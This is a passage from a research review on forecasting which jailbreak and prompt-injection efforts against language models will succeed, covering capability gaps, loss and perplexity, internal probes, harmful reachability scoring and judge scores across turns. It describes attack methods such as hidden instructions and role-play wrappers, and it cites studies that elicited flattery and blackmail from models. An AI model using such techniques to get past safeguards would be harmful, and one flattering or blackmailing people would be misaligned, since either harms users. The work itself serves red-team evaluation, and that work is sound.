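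The curve for the Qwen2.5 family of open models closely matched results for closed models from Google and OpenAI that were not used to fit it. This is good evidence that the relationship holds beyond the original data. When the researchers repeated one attack with a different set of harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often, but success rates rose with attacker capability in much the same way. An evaluator could therefore use the gap to rank pairs of models, but would need some results on the actual requests to predict a failure rate.

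However, four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, were far more robust than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually strict safety training was the reason. They excluded these four when they calculated how well target capability explains vulnerability (R² = 0.83), so that figure overstates how reliable the signal is. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a new model is another exception.

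The relationship can also reverse among weak models. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-ran 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models because those models could not follow complicated attacks. They might agree to help and then produce something incoherent or irrelevant.

Public competitions with human attackers showed a much weaker link. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, code and web pages. Across 13 models, the correlation between scores on a science exam and attack success was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, though both models scored about 85% on the exam. *Security Challenges in AI Agent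 Deployment* (2025) also reports limited correlation in an earlier competition with 22 models.

These results don't rule out the capability gap as a signal. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a strong relationship is still possible. The competitions also involved a different kind of attack and mostly leading models, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3. A signal that separates very weak models from very strong ones may not separate models of similar ability well. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, and their conclusion is probably the better guide for an evaluator choosing among frontier models.

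### Ranking models, attacks and requests

A signal that ranks models well may not help in choosing attacks or requests, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows. In that study, a one-shot persuasion attack and a tree search ranked three Anthropic models in the same order, from most to least robust: Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. The cheaper persuasion attack would have been enough to rank them.

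But the three models failed on largely different requests. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical subjects such as ransomware, where the other two almost never failed. Fable 5.1 was weak on psychological manipulation, where persuasion succeeded 45.6% of the time, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. An evaluator who chose requests for one model from another's failures would have spent much of the budget on requests unlikely to make that model fail.

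Some requests may still be easier across many models. *SALMAN* (2025) scores how robust a model is to each prompt before any attack runs. Attacks succeeded most often on the least robust tenth of prompts, and success fell steadily as robustness rose. Success rates were similar when the researchers ranked prompts using one model and attacked another. That is encouraging for open models, but the Anthropic results suggest that each model's safety training can override any general difficulty.

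The best attack also depends on the setting. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies against each of three types of agent: those that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list.

It also matters which models an attack has already worked on. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. The same pattern appeared in the earlier competition. Participants could adapt attacks from one model to another, which may exaggerate the transfer. Even so, one success against a robust model probably predicts further success better than many against weak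 models, and an average over all past targets hides this difference.

### When past results go stale

Past results are a useful signal only to the extent that the old test conditions match the new ones, including the judge and the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that any attack success rate (ASR) depends on both.

An attack's success rate can change sharply when the target is updated. The persuasion attack succeeded on 3.00% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5, and 7.63% (597 requests) against Fable 5.1. An evaluator who dropped the attack after the Fable 5 result would have missed those 597 failures. Franco had switched to a newer attacker model by the Fable 5.1 test, so the new target may not account for the whole increase.

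A new model version can also become more resistant to attack in one domain without improving in others. Timm and colleagues' expert found ten broadly effective biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Timm and colleagues also expect the exact wording of public jailbreaks to stop working sooner than the methods behind them, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely. A general method's past success rate should therefore remain useful for prediction longer than a particular prompt's.

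*Budgeted Attack Scheduling* measured how LlamaGuard made its ranking of attacks stale. It scored each request's difficulty as the share of the 30 attacks that failed, then compared the distributions of these scores in the original data and the new test. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic was 0.08 without a defence and 0.63 with LlamaGuard. This shows that the requests had become harder, but not that the ranking was wrong, because the order would have stayed the same if LlamaGuard had halved every attack's success rate. The change in the order was a clearer sign, as the attack that had been first fell out of the top ten and the one that had been seventh became the best.

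Small changes in rank mean much less. A success rate of 50% measured on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so attacks with similar rates could easily swap ranks by chance.

An evaluator can notice a large change without repeating the whole comparison. Suppose the favourite attacks used to succeed on 77% of requests within five attempts, and now succeed on only four of the first 20 requests. If the old rate still held, a result this poor would occur less than once in a million times. But the result doesn't show whether every attack has become weaker or only the favourites. If the seventh attack on the list is now the best, an evaluator who keeps to the old order and stops after five attempts will never try it. Some of the attempts on a new target should therefore go to attacks chosen at random from further down the list.

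## Signals read inside the target model: loss, perplexity and internal scores

Two models can refuse every request in a sample even though one is much closer to complying. Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. An evaluator who can read those probabilities, or the intermediate values used to compute them, may be able to tell a firm refusal from one that was close to compliance. Many of these signals need only a single pass through the model, so the evaluator doesn't have to generate or judge a reply.

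### Loss and perplexity

To measure loss, the evaluator picks a response that would begin a failure, such as a sentence agreeing to help, and calculates how likely the model is to write it. If x is the prompt and the chosen response consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁ | x) + ln p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of one token's probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token the model is certain to write has a loss of 0, one with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6. Some papers don't divide by n, which doesn't affect the ranking of prompts when the chosen response stays the same. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

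An average can hide the token that matters most. Suppose an evaluator scores the same ten-token response after two different prompts:

| | Loss on first token | Loss on each other token | Average loss | Perplexity | Probability of first token | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.7% | 0.27% |
| Prompt B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 45% | 0.03% |

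After prompt B, the model starts to agree nearly half the time. After prompt A, which looks more promising because it has the lower loss, the model almost never writes the first token and probably starts with a refusal instead.

The last column shows that the loss is right about the exact wording of the chosen response, which is about eight times as likely after prompt A. But the evaluator doesn't check for that wording. The chosen response is only one way to fail, and a model that has started to agree can continue in many other ways. It can also agree and then write something useless, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a failure either.

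### Who can read these signals

Anyone who has a model's weights, such as its developer or someone testing an open model, can compute its loss on any text. Outsiders who test a closed model depend on what the provider's interface returns, and users report that recent models return less than older ones. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A Google user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns log probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not.

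Some older models offer partial access to token probabilities. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows that GPT-4.1 nano accepts a request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position in its reply. An outsider could check whether a word of agreement was among the 20 most likely first tokens. But the later probabilities depend on what the model has already written, so they don't give the loss on a response the evaluator has chosen.

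Reasoning models also make the loss harder to interpret. They write out their reasoning before they answer, so the chance that they agree to a request depends on reasoning they haven't written yet when the evaluator scores the prompt.

An outsider could test an open model and hope that the closed one behaves similarly. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. The AUROC rose with the similarity of the two models' internal representations, and very similar models never showed weak transfer. But calculating that similarity requires internal data from both models, and the outsider has none from the closed one.

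### Loss at the first step

Some automated attacks work by reducing the loss over many steps, so the loss at the first step is a natural early signal. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, compared 18 starting points for each request on Llama-2 and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.74 between first-step loss and the number of steps to success. The relationship was weaker on Vicuna, a less robust model. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) reports that successful attempts, on average, start and end with a lower loss than failed ones. However, Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that some low-loss candidates failed and some higher-loss ones succeeded. They traced the low-loss failures to a first token that remained unlikely, as in the example of prompt A.

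These findings are compatible. If loss and steps to success have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a rank correlation of 0.74 means that loss correctly orders about 77% of pairs of starting points. That is good enough to drop the worst starting points, but an evaluator who keeps only the one with the lowest loss will often miss a better one. Reading the loss on the first token separately takes no extra computation and would catch some of these errors.

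The correlation of 0.74 applies only to starting points for the same request, and those starting points differed widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. It does not show whether one request deserves more of the budget than another, because requests usually have different chosen responses, and a response may have a high loss only because its wording is unusual. Llama-2 and Vicuna also date from 2023, and a correlation found on them may not hold for current models.

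### Perplexity

No study appears to have directly tested whether a change in perplexity during an effort predicts its later success. The available studies measure the perplexity of a prompt or reply at one moment and compare it with the outcome of the same attempt.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) found that replies with high perplexity almost always received low judge scores, while the perplexity of the prompt was less informative. The first result is unsurprising, because a reply to which the model assigns very low probability is usually incoherent. An evaluator could therefore use high perplexity as a sign that the current attempt has failed. But by then a judge can grade the reply directly, and one failed attempt doesn't show that the next will fail too.

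The evidence that a prompt's perplexity predicts whether an attack will succeed is mostly negative. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested prompt perplexity on 350 adversarial prompts, of which 133 succeeded. The AUROC was 0.487, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.55, so perplexity was at best a very weak signal on these prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined a filter that blocks prompts with unusually high perplexity. The filter blocked none of 3,000 cases at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The attacks were fluent text, and the filter's designers had acknowledged that it would miss prompts written by people. Differences in perplexity below those thresholds could still be useful, but the AUROC of 0.487 gives little reason to expect that.

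### Scores that detect harmful intent

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes performed about as well as classifiers based on language models while using a fraction of the compute, though no single method was best on every type of data.

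Most internal safety scores are trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In August 2026, Luo and colleagues tested whether the prompts with the highest scores are the most dangerous and deserve the most attention from a red team, and found the opposite.

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and prepared each in two versions, one plain and one wrapped in text meant to get past the model's safeguards. The wrappers came from five families, such as role-play and claims of authority. The main target was Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each prompt using attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a text influences the others. They inserted a short fixed marker into the instructions before the user's text and measured the model's attention to it after the model had read the whole prompt. Because the marker stayed in the same place, a wrapper could not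 change the score by moving the point of measurement. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts converted the attention pattern into a score between 0 and 1.

The score was good at its intended task of separating harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC of 0.936 for plain requests and 0.803 for wrapped ones. Wrapping made harmful requests harder to recognise, and it also raised the share that produced a harmful reply from 5% to 27%.

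Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 succeeded. The score usually ranked the successes below the failures, with an AUROC of 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343).

A plausible explanation is that the model tends to answer requests it doesn't recognise as harmful. Luo and colleagues hypothesise that wrapping may weaken the features that indicate harmful intent and separately change what makes the model comply. The reversal also appeared among plain requests, so the wrappers did not create it, although only five plain requests succeeded.

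Researchers often represent refusal as a direction in the hidden states, calculated by subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) also found that attacks that moved the hidden state further away from refusal succeeded more often on all four models tested, while the position of the unmodified request clearly predicted success on only some of them. For Luo and colleagues' score, by contrast, the level after wrapping predicted the outcome much better than the change from the plain version (AUROC 0.421). The two studies measured different quantities and used different attacks, so it remains unclear when an evaluator should use the shift and when the level.

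In an extreme case, an attack can remove the signal altogether. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 attacked ones. The researchers had set its threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark, many of which presumably resembled harmful ones.

### Why reversing the score is not enough

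An AUROC of 0.220 becomes 0.780 if the evaluator reverses the ranking and continues the efforts with the lowest scores. The reversed ranking would be a useful signal if it were consistent, but its strength varied. When Luo and colleagues compared requests only with others in the same wrapper family, the AUROC was 0.333 (0.667 reversed), so part of the original effect came from differences between families. On the 350 WildJailbreak prompts from the perplexity test, the AUROC was 0.359 (0.641 reversed).

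On Mistral, another small open model, the same score had an AUROC of 0.491, which is so close to chance that reversing the score would not help. Mistral complied with 68 of the 100 plain requests and 70 of the wrapped ones, so the wrappers made little difference. Across seven stronger attacks on Llama, the AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 under the main judge and from 0.21 to 0.54 under a second judge.

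Luo and colleagues pooled 23 such comparisons and obtained an AUROC of 0.313, with a confidence interval of 0.212 to 0.422. The comparisons overlapped so much that they carried about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. This is good evidence that a score for harmful intent doesn't rank successes first, but weaker evidence that the reversed score would work on a new target or attack.

The results are another reason for outsiders to be careful about using an open model in place of a closed one. When Llama, Mistral and Qwen scored the same 100 prompts, the correlations between their scores were only 0.42 to 0.54.

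### Scores trained on outcomes

Luo and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the same internal features, using labels that showed which attacks had succeeded. They tested it only on requests it had not seen in training, and its AUROC on the wrapped harmful requests was 0.930. The features therefore contained information about attack success, but the earlier classifier had learned to detect something else.

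The practical difference is large. Luo and colleagues set a threshold for the harmful-intent score that should block 5% of harmless prompts, and it flagged 35 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many of the 27 successes an evaluator would keep by continuing 35 efforts chosen in different ways.

| How the evaluator chooses 35 of 100 efforts | Successes kept, out of 27 |
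|---|---|
| Highest harmful-intent scores | 4 |
| At random | 9.5 on average |
| Highest outcome-trained scores | 23 |

The outcome-trained score had an AUROC of 0.875 (confidence interval 0.800 to 0.939) when Luo and colleagues held out a whole wrapper family, and 0.725 when they repeated the procedure on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak test used different prompts from the same dataset for training and testing, so it doesn't show that a classifier trained on the five wrapper families would work there.

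The 0.875 result looks much better than that of Kirch and colleagues, whose classifiers often did worse than random guessing on new attack methods. One of their five target models was the same version of Llama. The results probably differ because the five wrapper families are similar, since all of them put fixed text around a readable request. Kirch and colleagues used more varied methods, including some that alter the spelling of the request. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their classifier transfers to other kinds of attack.

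Simpler signals also come fairly close. Predicting from each wrapper family's success rate alone gives an AUROC of about 0.77 on the wrapped requests. On WildJailbreak, a classifier using only the words in the prompt reached 0.651, and adding the model's internals raised this by about 0.08 (confidence interval 0.016 to 0.139). Under a second judge, which counted only 14 of the 27 successes, the outcome-trained score's AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.883. With so few successes, the data could no longer show whether that score added information beyond each family's success rate. The harmful-intent score's AUROC was 0.220 under both judges.

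Training a score on outcomes also requires successful attacks, which are scarce on a robust target such as Claude Fable 5. The score predicts how the model will reply to one prompt, so skipping that prompt saves only one reply and its grading. To save the remaining 90 calls of a long effort, the evaluator needs to know whether later versions of the prompt will succeed, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether the score predicts this.

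### Harmful reachability

Loss considers one wording of a failure. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, published in October, tried to cover many wordings at once. They define harmful reachability as the total probability of all continuations that a judge would label harmful:

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every harmful continuation y of L tokens

Computing this exactly is impossible in practice. With tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, the number of continuations is astronomical even for short replies. Kapoor and colleagues therefore use an approximation that they call bounded continuation analysis (BCA), which has three steps:

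1. Starting from the prompt, keep only the likeliest next tokens, until they cover 99% of the probability or there are two of them, whichever comes first.
2. Repeat this after each token kept, to a depth of eight tokens. The result is a tree with at most 2⁸ = 256 partial replies.
3. Have a judge label each partial reply as harmful or safe, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

In the paper's illustration, the likeliest reply is a refusal, but the harmful branches have a combined probability of 0.28.

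BCA gives a lower bound on harmful reachability, because any of the branches it discards could be harmful. If the branches it keeps have a total probability M, the true value lies between the BCA score and that score plus 1 − M. If the two tokens kept at each step always covered 99% of the probability, M would be at least 0.99⁸, or 92%. But if they covered only 90% at each step, M would be 43%, leaving more than half of the probability unexamined. BCA also looks only eight tokens ahead, or about six words, so it mostly measures how likely the model is to begin complying.

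Kapoor and colleagues applied BCA to four small open models and 100 plain harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely reply, none of the replies counted as harmful. Yet the BCA score was 0.211 for Mistral and between 0.002 and 0.004 for the other three models. This difference could help an evaluator who has only identical refusals, but random sampling would also have revealed it. If every request had a 0.211 probability of producing a harmful reply, sampling five replies per request would expose about 69% of the requests. The count of zero also depends on the test's design, since Luo and colleagues counted 68 harmful replies from the same version of Mistral to the same requests.

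The ranking of the models changed when Kapoor and colleagues put the requests into 18 jailbreak templates. The highest BCA score across the templates was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for both Qwen models. An evaluator who relied on the scores for plain requests would have expected Mistral to be the weakest.

To test whether BCA predicts real failures, the researchers sampled 100 full replies for each of 540 request-template pairs and had a different judge grade them. The Spearman correlation between BCA score and success rate was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. Choosing the template with the highest BCA score for each request succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as choosing a template at random. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because some templates work better on almost every request and past success rates would identify them. But BCA still helped predict success in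 a statistical model that accounted for differences between templates and between requests, so it adds some information about which template suits which request.

### BCA in place of a judge

Kapoor and colleagues also used BCA during a tree search, in which a judge normally scores the candidate prompts to decide which ones continue to the next level. They replaced the judge's score with the BCA score and left the rest of the search unchanged. They ran each version 120 times on each of four targets. The table shows how often the search returned a successful jailbreak. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one of the first two versions succeeded.

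| Target | Judge prunes and makes the final choice | BCA prunes, judge makes the final choice | BCA does both | Either of the first two succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% | 51.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% | 74.2% |

For pruning, BCA was about as good as the judge. It did better on three targets, though the gain was clear only on DeepSeek, and slightly worse on Mistral. In a simpler search that repeatedly revises one prompt, it roughly matched the judge on three targets and trailed by ten percentage points on Mistral.

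The two versions found partly different failures. On Qwen, both succeeded in 20.0% of runs, only the judge's version in 13.3%, and only BCA's in 18.3%. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the signals complement each other and that a red team should use both. (Their percentages for Llama in this comparison fit 51 runs rather than the stated 120, so that row's last figure is less certain.)

But running both versions takes twice as much computation, and a second search guided by the same judge would also find some new failures by chance. On Qwen, where the judge's success rate is 33.3%, at least one of two independent judge-guided searches would succeed 55.5% of the time. That is more than the 51.7% for the judge and BCA together, and the same holds for the other three targets. This comparison is inconclusive, because some requests are harder than others, so real repeats would succeed on the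 same requests more often than independent searches would. To show that BCA finds different failures, rather than just more of them, the evaluator would have to compare the combination with two actual judge-guided searches.

BCA was a poor way to choose the final prompt. On DeepSeek, 73.3% of its searches contained a successful jailbreak, but it selected a successful prompt in only 31.7% of searches. This is probably because BCA scores only the start of the reply. A prompt can make the model very likely to begin agreeably and still lead to a vague or harmless answer, which a judge notices only by reading the full reply.

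The method also requires 255 next-token calculations to build a full tree for each candidate, about as many as generating a 255-token reply. The judge must then label up to 256 fragments instead of one reply. An evaluator choosing between the two signals should therefore compare them on the same total budget for computation and judging, rather than on the same number of candidates.

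## Judge scores after a few turns

Most outside evaluators can't read a model's probabilities or hidden states, but they always have the transcript. A judge can grade how close each reply came to a failure, and the evaluator can use the grades from the first few turns to decide which conversations to continue. This works on closed models and requires extra calls only to the judge, not to the target.

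### Turning scores into rules

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) scores replies on a five-point scale: 1 for a flat refusal, 2 for a refusal that acknowledges the topic or offers alternatives, 3 for general content that nobody could act on, 4 for specific and mostly usable content, and 5 for a complete answer. An effort succeeds when the median of three judges' scores reaches 4.

An evaluator can use such a scale in several ways. The table gives an example rule for each, with a checkpoint after the third turn. The cut-offs are only illustrations.

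| Signal | Continue after turn 3 if | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Graded score | The best score so far is among the top 30 of 100 efforts | Many efforts tie, so chance decides |
| Change between turns | The score has risen by at least one point since turn 1 | The errors in two scores add up |
| Partial compliance | Any reply has scored 3 | The target may give general facts and never go further |
| Kind of refusal | The latest refusal scored 2 rather than 1 | Judges often disagree about this boundary |
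| Task stages | An AI agent has completed at least one of four stages | The last stage may be the only well-defended one |

Judge scores often tie, which makes it hard to choose between efforts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded ordinary chat answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and similar answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Ties would be even more common on a robust target, where most replies score 1 or 2 out of 5. In a separate test, asking the judge which of two answers was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the judge's gain over random choice from 21% to 61% of a perfect judge's gain. But comparing every pair among 100 efforts takes 4,950 judge calls.

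A rise in the score is also easy to misread. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points. A conversation making no progress would then appear to gain 2 points or more about one time in six.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a reply in a long conversation may refuse the final request and still contain useful intermediate information. A yes-or-no judge would miss this partial compliance. Scoring task stages depends less on a judge, since a program can often check whether an agent has opened a file or sent a message.

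A cut-off that works in a pilot may fail later, whatever the signal. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested a judge that decided when a question-answering system had retrieved enough documents. The researchers required 90% precision on validation data, but 27 of the 69 early stops (39%) in the final test were unsafe.

### Progress and prediction

A score of 3 shows that the target has said something relevant, but it may not go on to say more. Some requests draw general information under almost any attack. In Landesberg's data, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the agreement therefore came from differences between prompts, which don't help an evaluator choose between two attacks on one request.

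Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, separate progress from prediction by asking a judge two different questions. One is how strongly the target's replies so far exhibit the behaviour under test. The other is how strongly the judge expects the target to exhibit it in the coming turns. They also define a value for each turn that gives credit for what follows:

V_t = r_t + 0.9 × V_{t+1}

Here r_t is the judge's score at turn t, from 0 to 1, and the value of the last turn is its score. If three turns score 0, 0 and 1, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first turn scores 0 but has a high value because it led to a failure. An evaluator who runs a pilot of full-length conversations can then calculate these values and check whether the early scores tracked them.

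The study also contains the most direct available test of a judge's forecasts. An auditor model tried to elicit 18 behaviours, such as flattery and blackmail, from three Gemma 3 models in 12-turn conversations. At every turn, the search kept four of up to eight candidate branches, choosing them either at random or using Claude Opus 4.8's forecasts of where each branch was heading. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the finished conversations. The table shows the average highest score reached.

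| How the search chose branches | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| By the judge's forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Forecasts helped on the two smaller models. On the largest, the gain of 0.04 had a margin of error of 0.07, so it may be due to chance. The forecasts took 288 judge calls per audit on top of 96 calls to the target, and random selection got no extra budget to match. Evaluators with access to the target's internal state can instead use a classifier, which did about as well as the judge and needs no judge calls.

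The experiment didn't include a search guided by the score so far, so it can't show that a forecast works better than that score. It also used forecasts only to choose among branches of one conversation. Stopping an effort altogether is harder to justify, because nothing is left running.

### What happens after a low or high first score

*ADVERSA* followed whole conversations. A fine-tuned attacker model pursued five harmful objectives against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each pairing of objective and target model got one conversation of up to ten turns. The same three models served as judges, and the attacker never saw their scores.

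Four of the 15 conversations succeeded. Three succeeded on the first turn with a score of 5 from every judge, whereas almost no effort in the agent benchmark described earlier succeeded that soon. The other 12 conversations used 100 more turns and produced one success. Scores in the 11 unsuccessful conversations varied at first, then settled at 1 or 2 by turns six to ten, so they did not build gradually towards compliance.

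In the one later success, GPT-5.2 refused on the first turn but gave detailed help on the second. The three judges scored the refusal 1, 2 and 1. A rule that ended conversations after a flat refusal would have missed this success under two of the judges' scores, but not under the third's. With one success among 12 open conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of later success runs from 0.2% to 38%, so the data neither support nor rule out stopping after a first refusal.

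A low score can also result from a failure by the attacker. Three turns in the study produced no attack because the attacker model refused, and an evaluator should record such turns as missing. In earlier trials that ran past about 15 turns, the attacker gradually stopped pursuing its objective and began thanking the target for its insights. Scores would fall in such a conversation even if the target had not become more resistant.

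*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of the earlier turns in successful conversations were redundant, and that attacks could recover from an early refusal on one target model but rarely did on another. An evaluator who stops efforts after a refusal should therefore test that rule on each target.

Forecasts from features of the conversation have done better, though for a milder failure. Li and colleagues built a monitor for models under pressure to abandon a correct answer. At each turn, it used a survival model to estimate the chance of failure within the next two turns, based on the subject, the difficulty, which model was under pressure, and how far each prompt departed from earlier ones.

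Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed. The monitor raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. About 87% of its alerts were correct, but that share depends on the high failure rate of 63%. If only 5% of conversations had failed, the same detection and false-alert rates would make 17% of alerts correct. The survival model summarises how much the prompts changed over a conversation. If that summary included later turns, the monitor used information that an evaluator would not have at a checkpoint.

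No study appears to have tested any of the five signals in the first table by measuring it at a fixed early turn, running every jailbreak effort to the full budget, and reporting how well the signal predicted later success. *ADVERSA* comes closest but has only one relevant success.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a simple method from another field that would suit such a test. The researchers run every conversation to the end once, save it, and replay each stopping rule on the same recordings. They count the judge calls that a rule needs separately from those that measure the final result. The outcome should also exclude anything that happened before the checkpoint. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues recorded transcripts of AI agents and has the judge assess only the actions taken after the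 new run begins.

### How accurate the judges are

Even a well-designed test depends on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared judges with people on 6,642 attack outputs. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and with four automated attacks. A first judge, StrongREJECT, graded every output from 0 to 1. People then labelled only outputs graded above 0.5, because most of the rest were refusals or irrelevant text.

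The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers through the company Labelbox for the other 4,272. The hired labellers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether an output was harmful. Labels ran from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or more counted as harmful. The labels measured the model's willingness to help, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful.

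Only 1,437 of the outputs, or 22%, were harmful according to the labels, although the first judge had flagged all of them. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

The researchers expected judges to struggle with three kinds of shift. With attack shift, attacks can produce garbled text unlike anything in a judge's training data. With model shift, a judge tested on one model's replies may misread another's style. With data shift, the subject changes, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

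They tested four other judges on 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. The shifts also interacted. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC of between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack.

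Later outputs in an attack were no more harmful than earlier ones, and judges didn't consistently score them higher. This is probably partly because the first judge filtered out most refusals. Still, among the replies that passed the filter, a judge's score was a poor indicator of how far an attack had progressed.

The "coin flip" result comes from a difficult set of outputs. Including obvious refusals would have raised the judges' accuracy, and newer general-purpose models may be better judges. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which concerns research misconduct, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 91% of responses. But for multi-turn attacks, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for two of its target models.

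The difficult set is also the relevant one for triage, because an evaluator who continues the highest-scoring efforts is choosing among replies that a judge has already flagged. The study can't show how many real failures the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the outputs that judge rated safe.

### One judge for both the signal and the verdict

Using the same judge at the checkpoint and at the end hides the judge's errors. Suppose 10 of 100 efforts would produce real failures, and another 10 would produce harmless text that the judge always mistakes for a failure. Triage uses the early scores to pick 30 efforts to continue, which include 5 of the real failures and all 10 of the false ones. By the judge's labels, triage kept 15 of 20 failures, a recall of 75%. The true recall is 50%, because only 5 of those 15 are real.

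The same errors distort comparisons between attacks. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attack that sends 100 independent variants of a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Triage based on the uncorrected scores would have given the most budget to the weakest attack.

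### Selection on noisy scores

Random errors cause trouble even when a judge has no consistent bias. Suppose early scores average 3 out of 10, and half of their variance is error. If true scores and errors are roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate of an effort's true score is

expected true score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, here 0.5. An effort that scores 7 has an expected true score of 3 + 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 5. It is probably better than average, but luck probably raised its score.

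When an evaluator picks the highest-scoring efforts out of many, those scores are usually too high. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the top five of 100 will average about 7, while their true scores will average about 5. A second, independent score for an effort that first scored 7 would be lower about seven times in eight. The evaluator could easily misread that drop as the target becoming more resistant.

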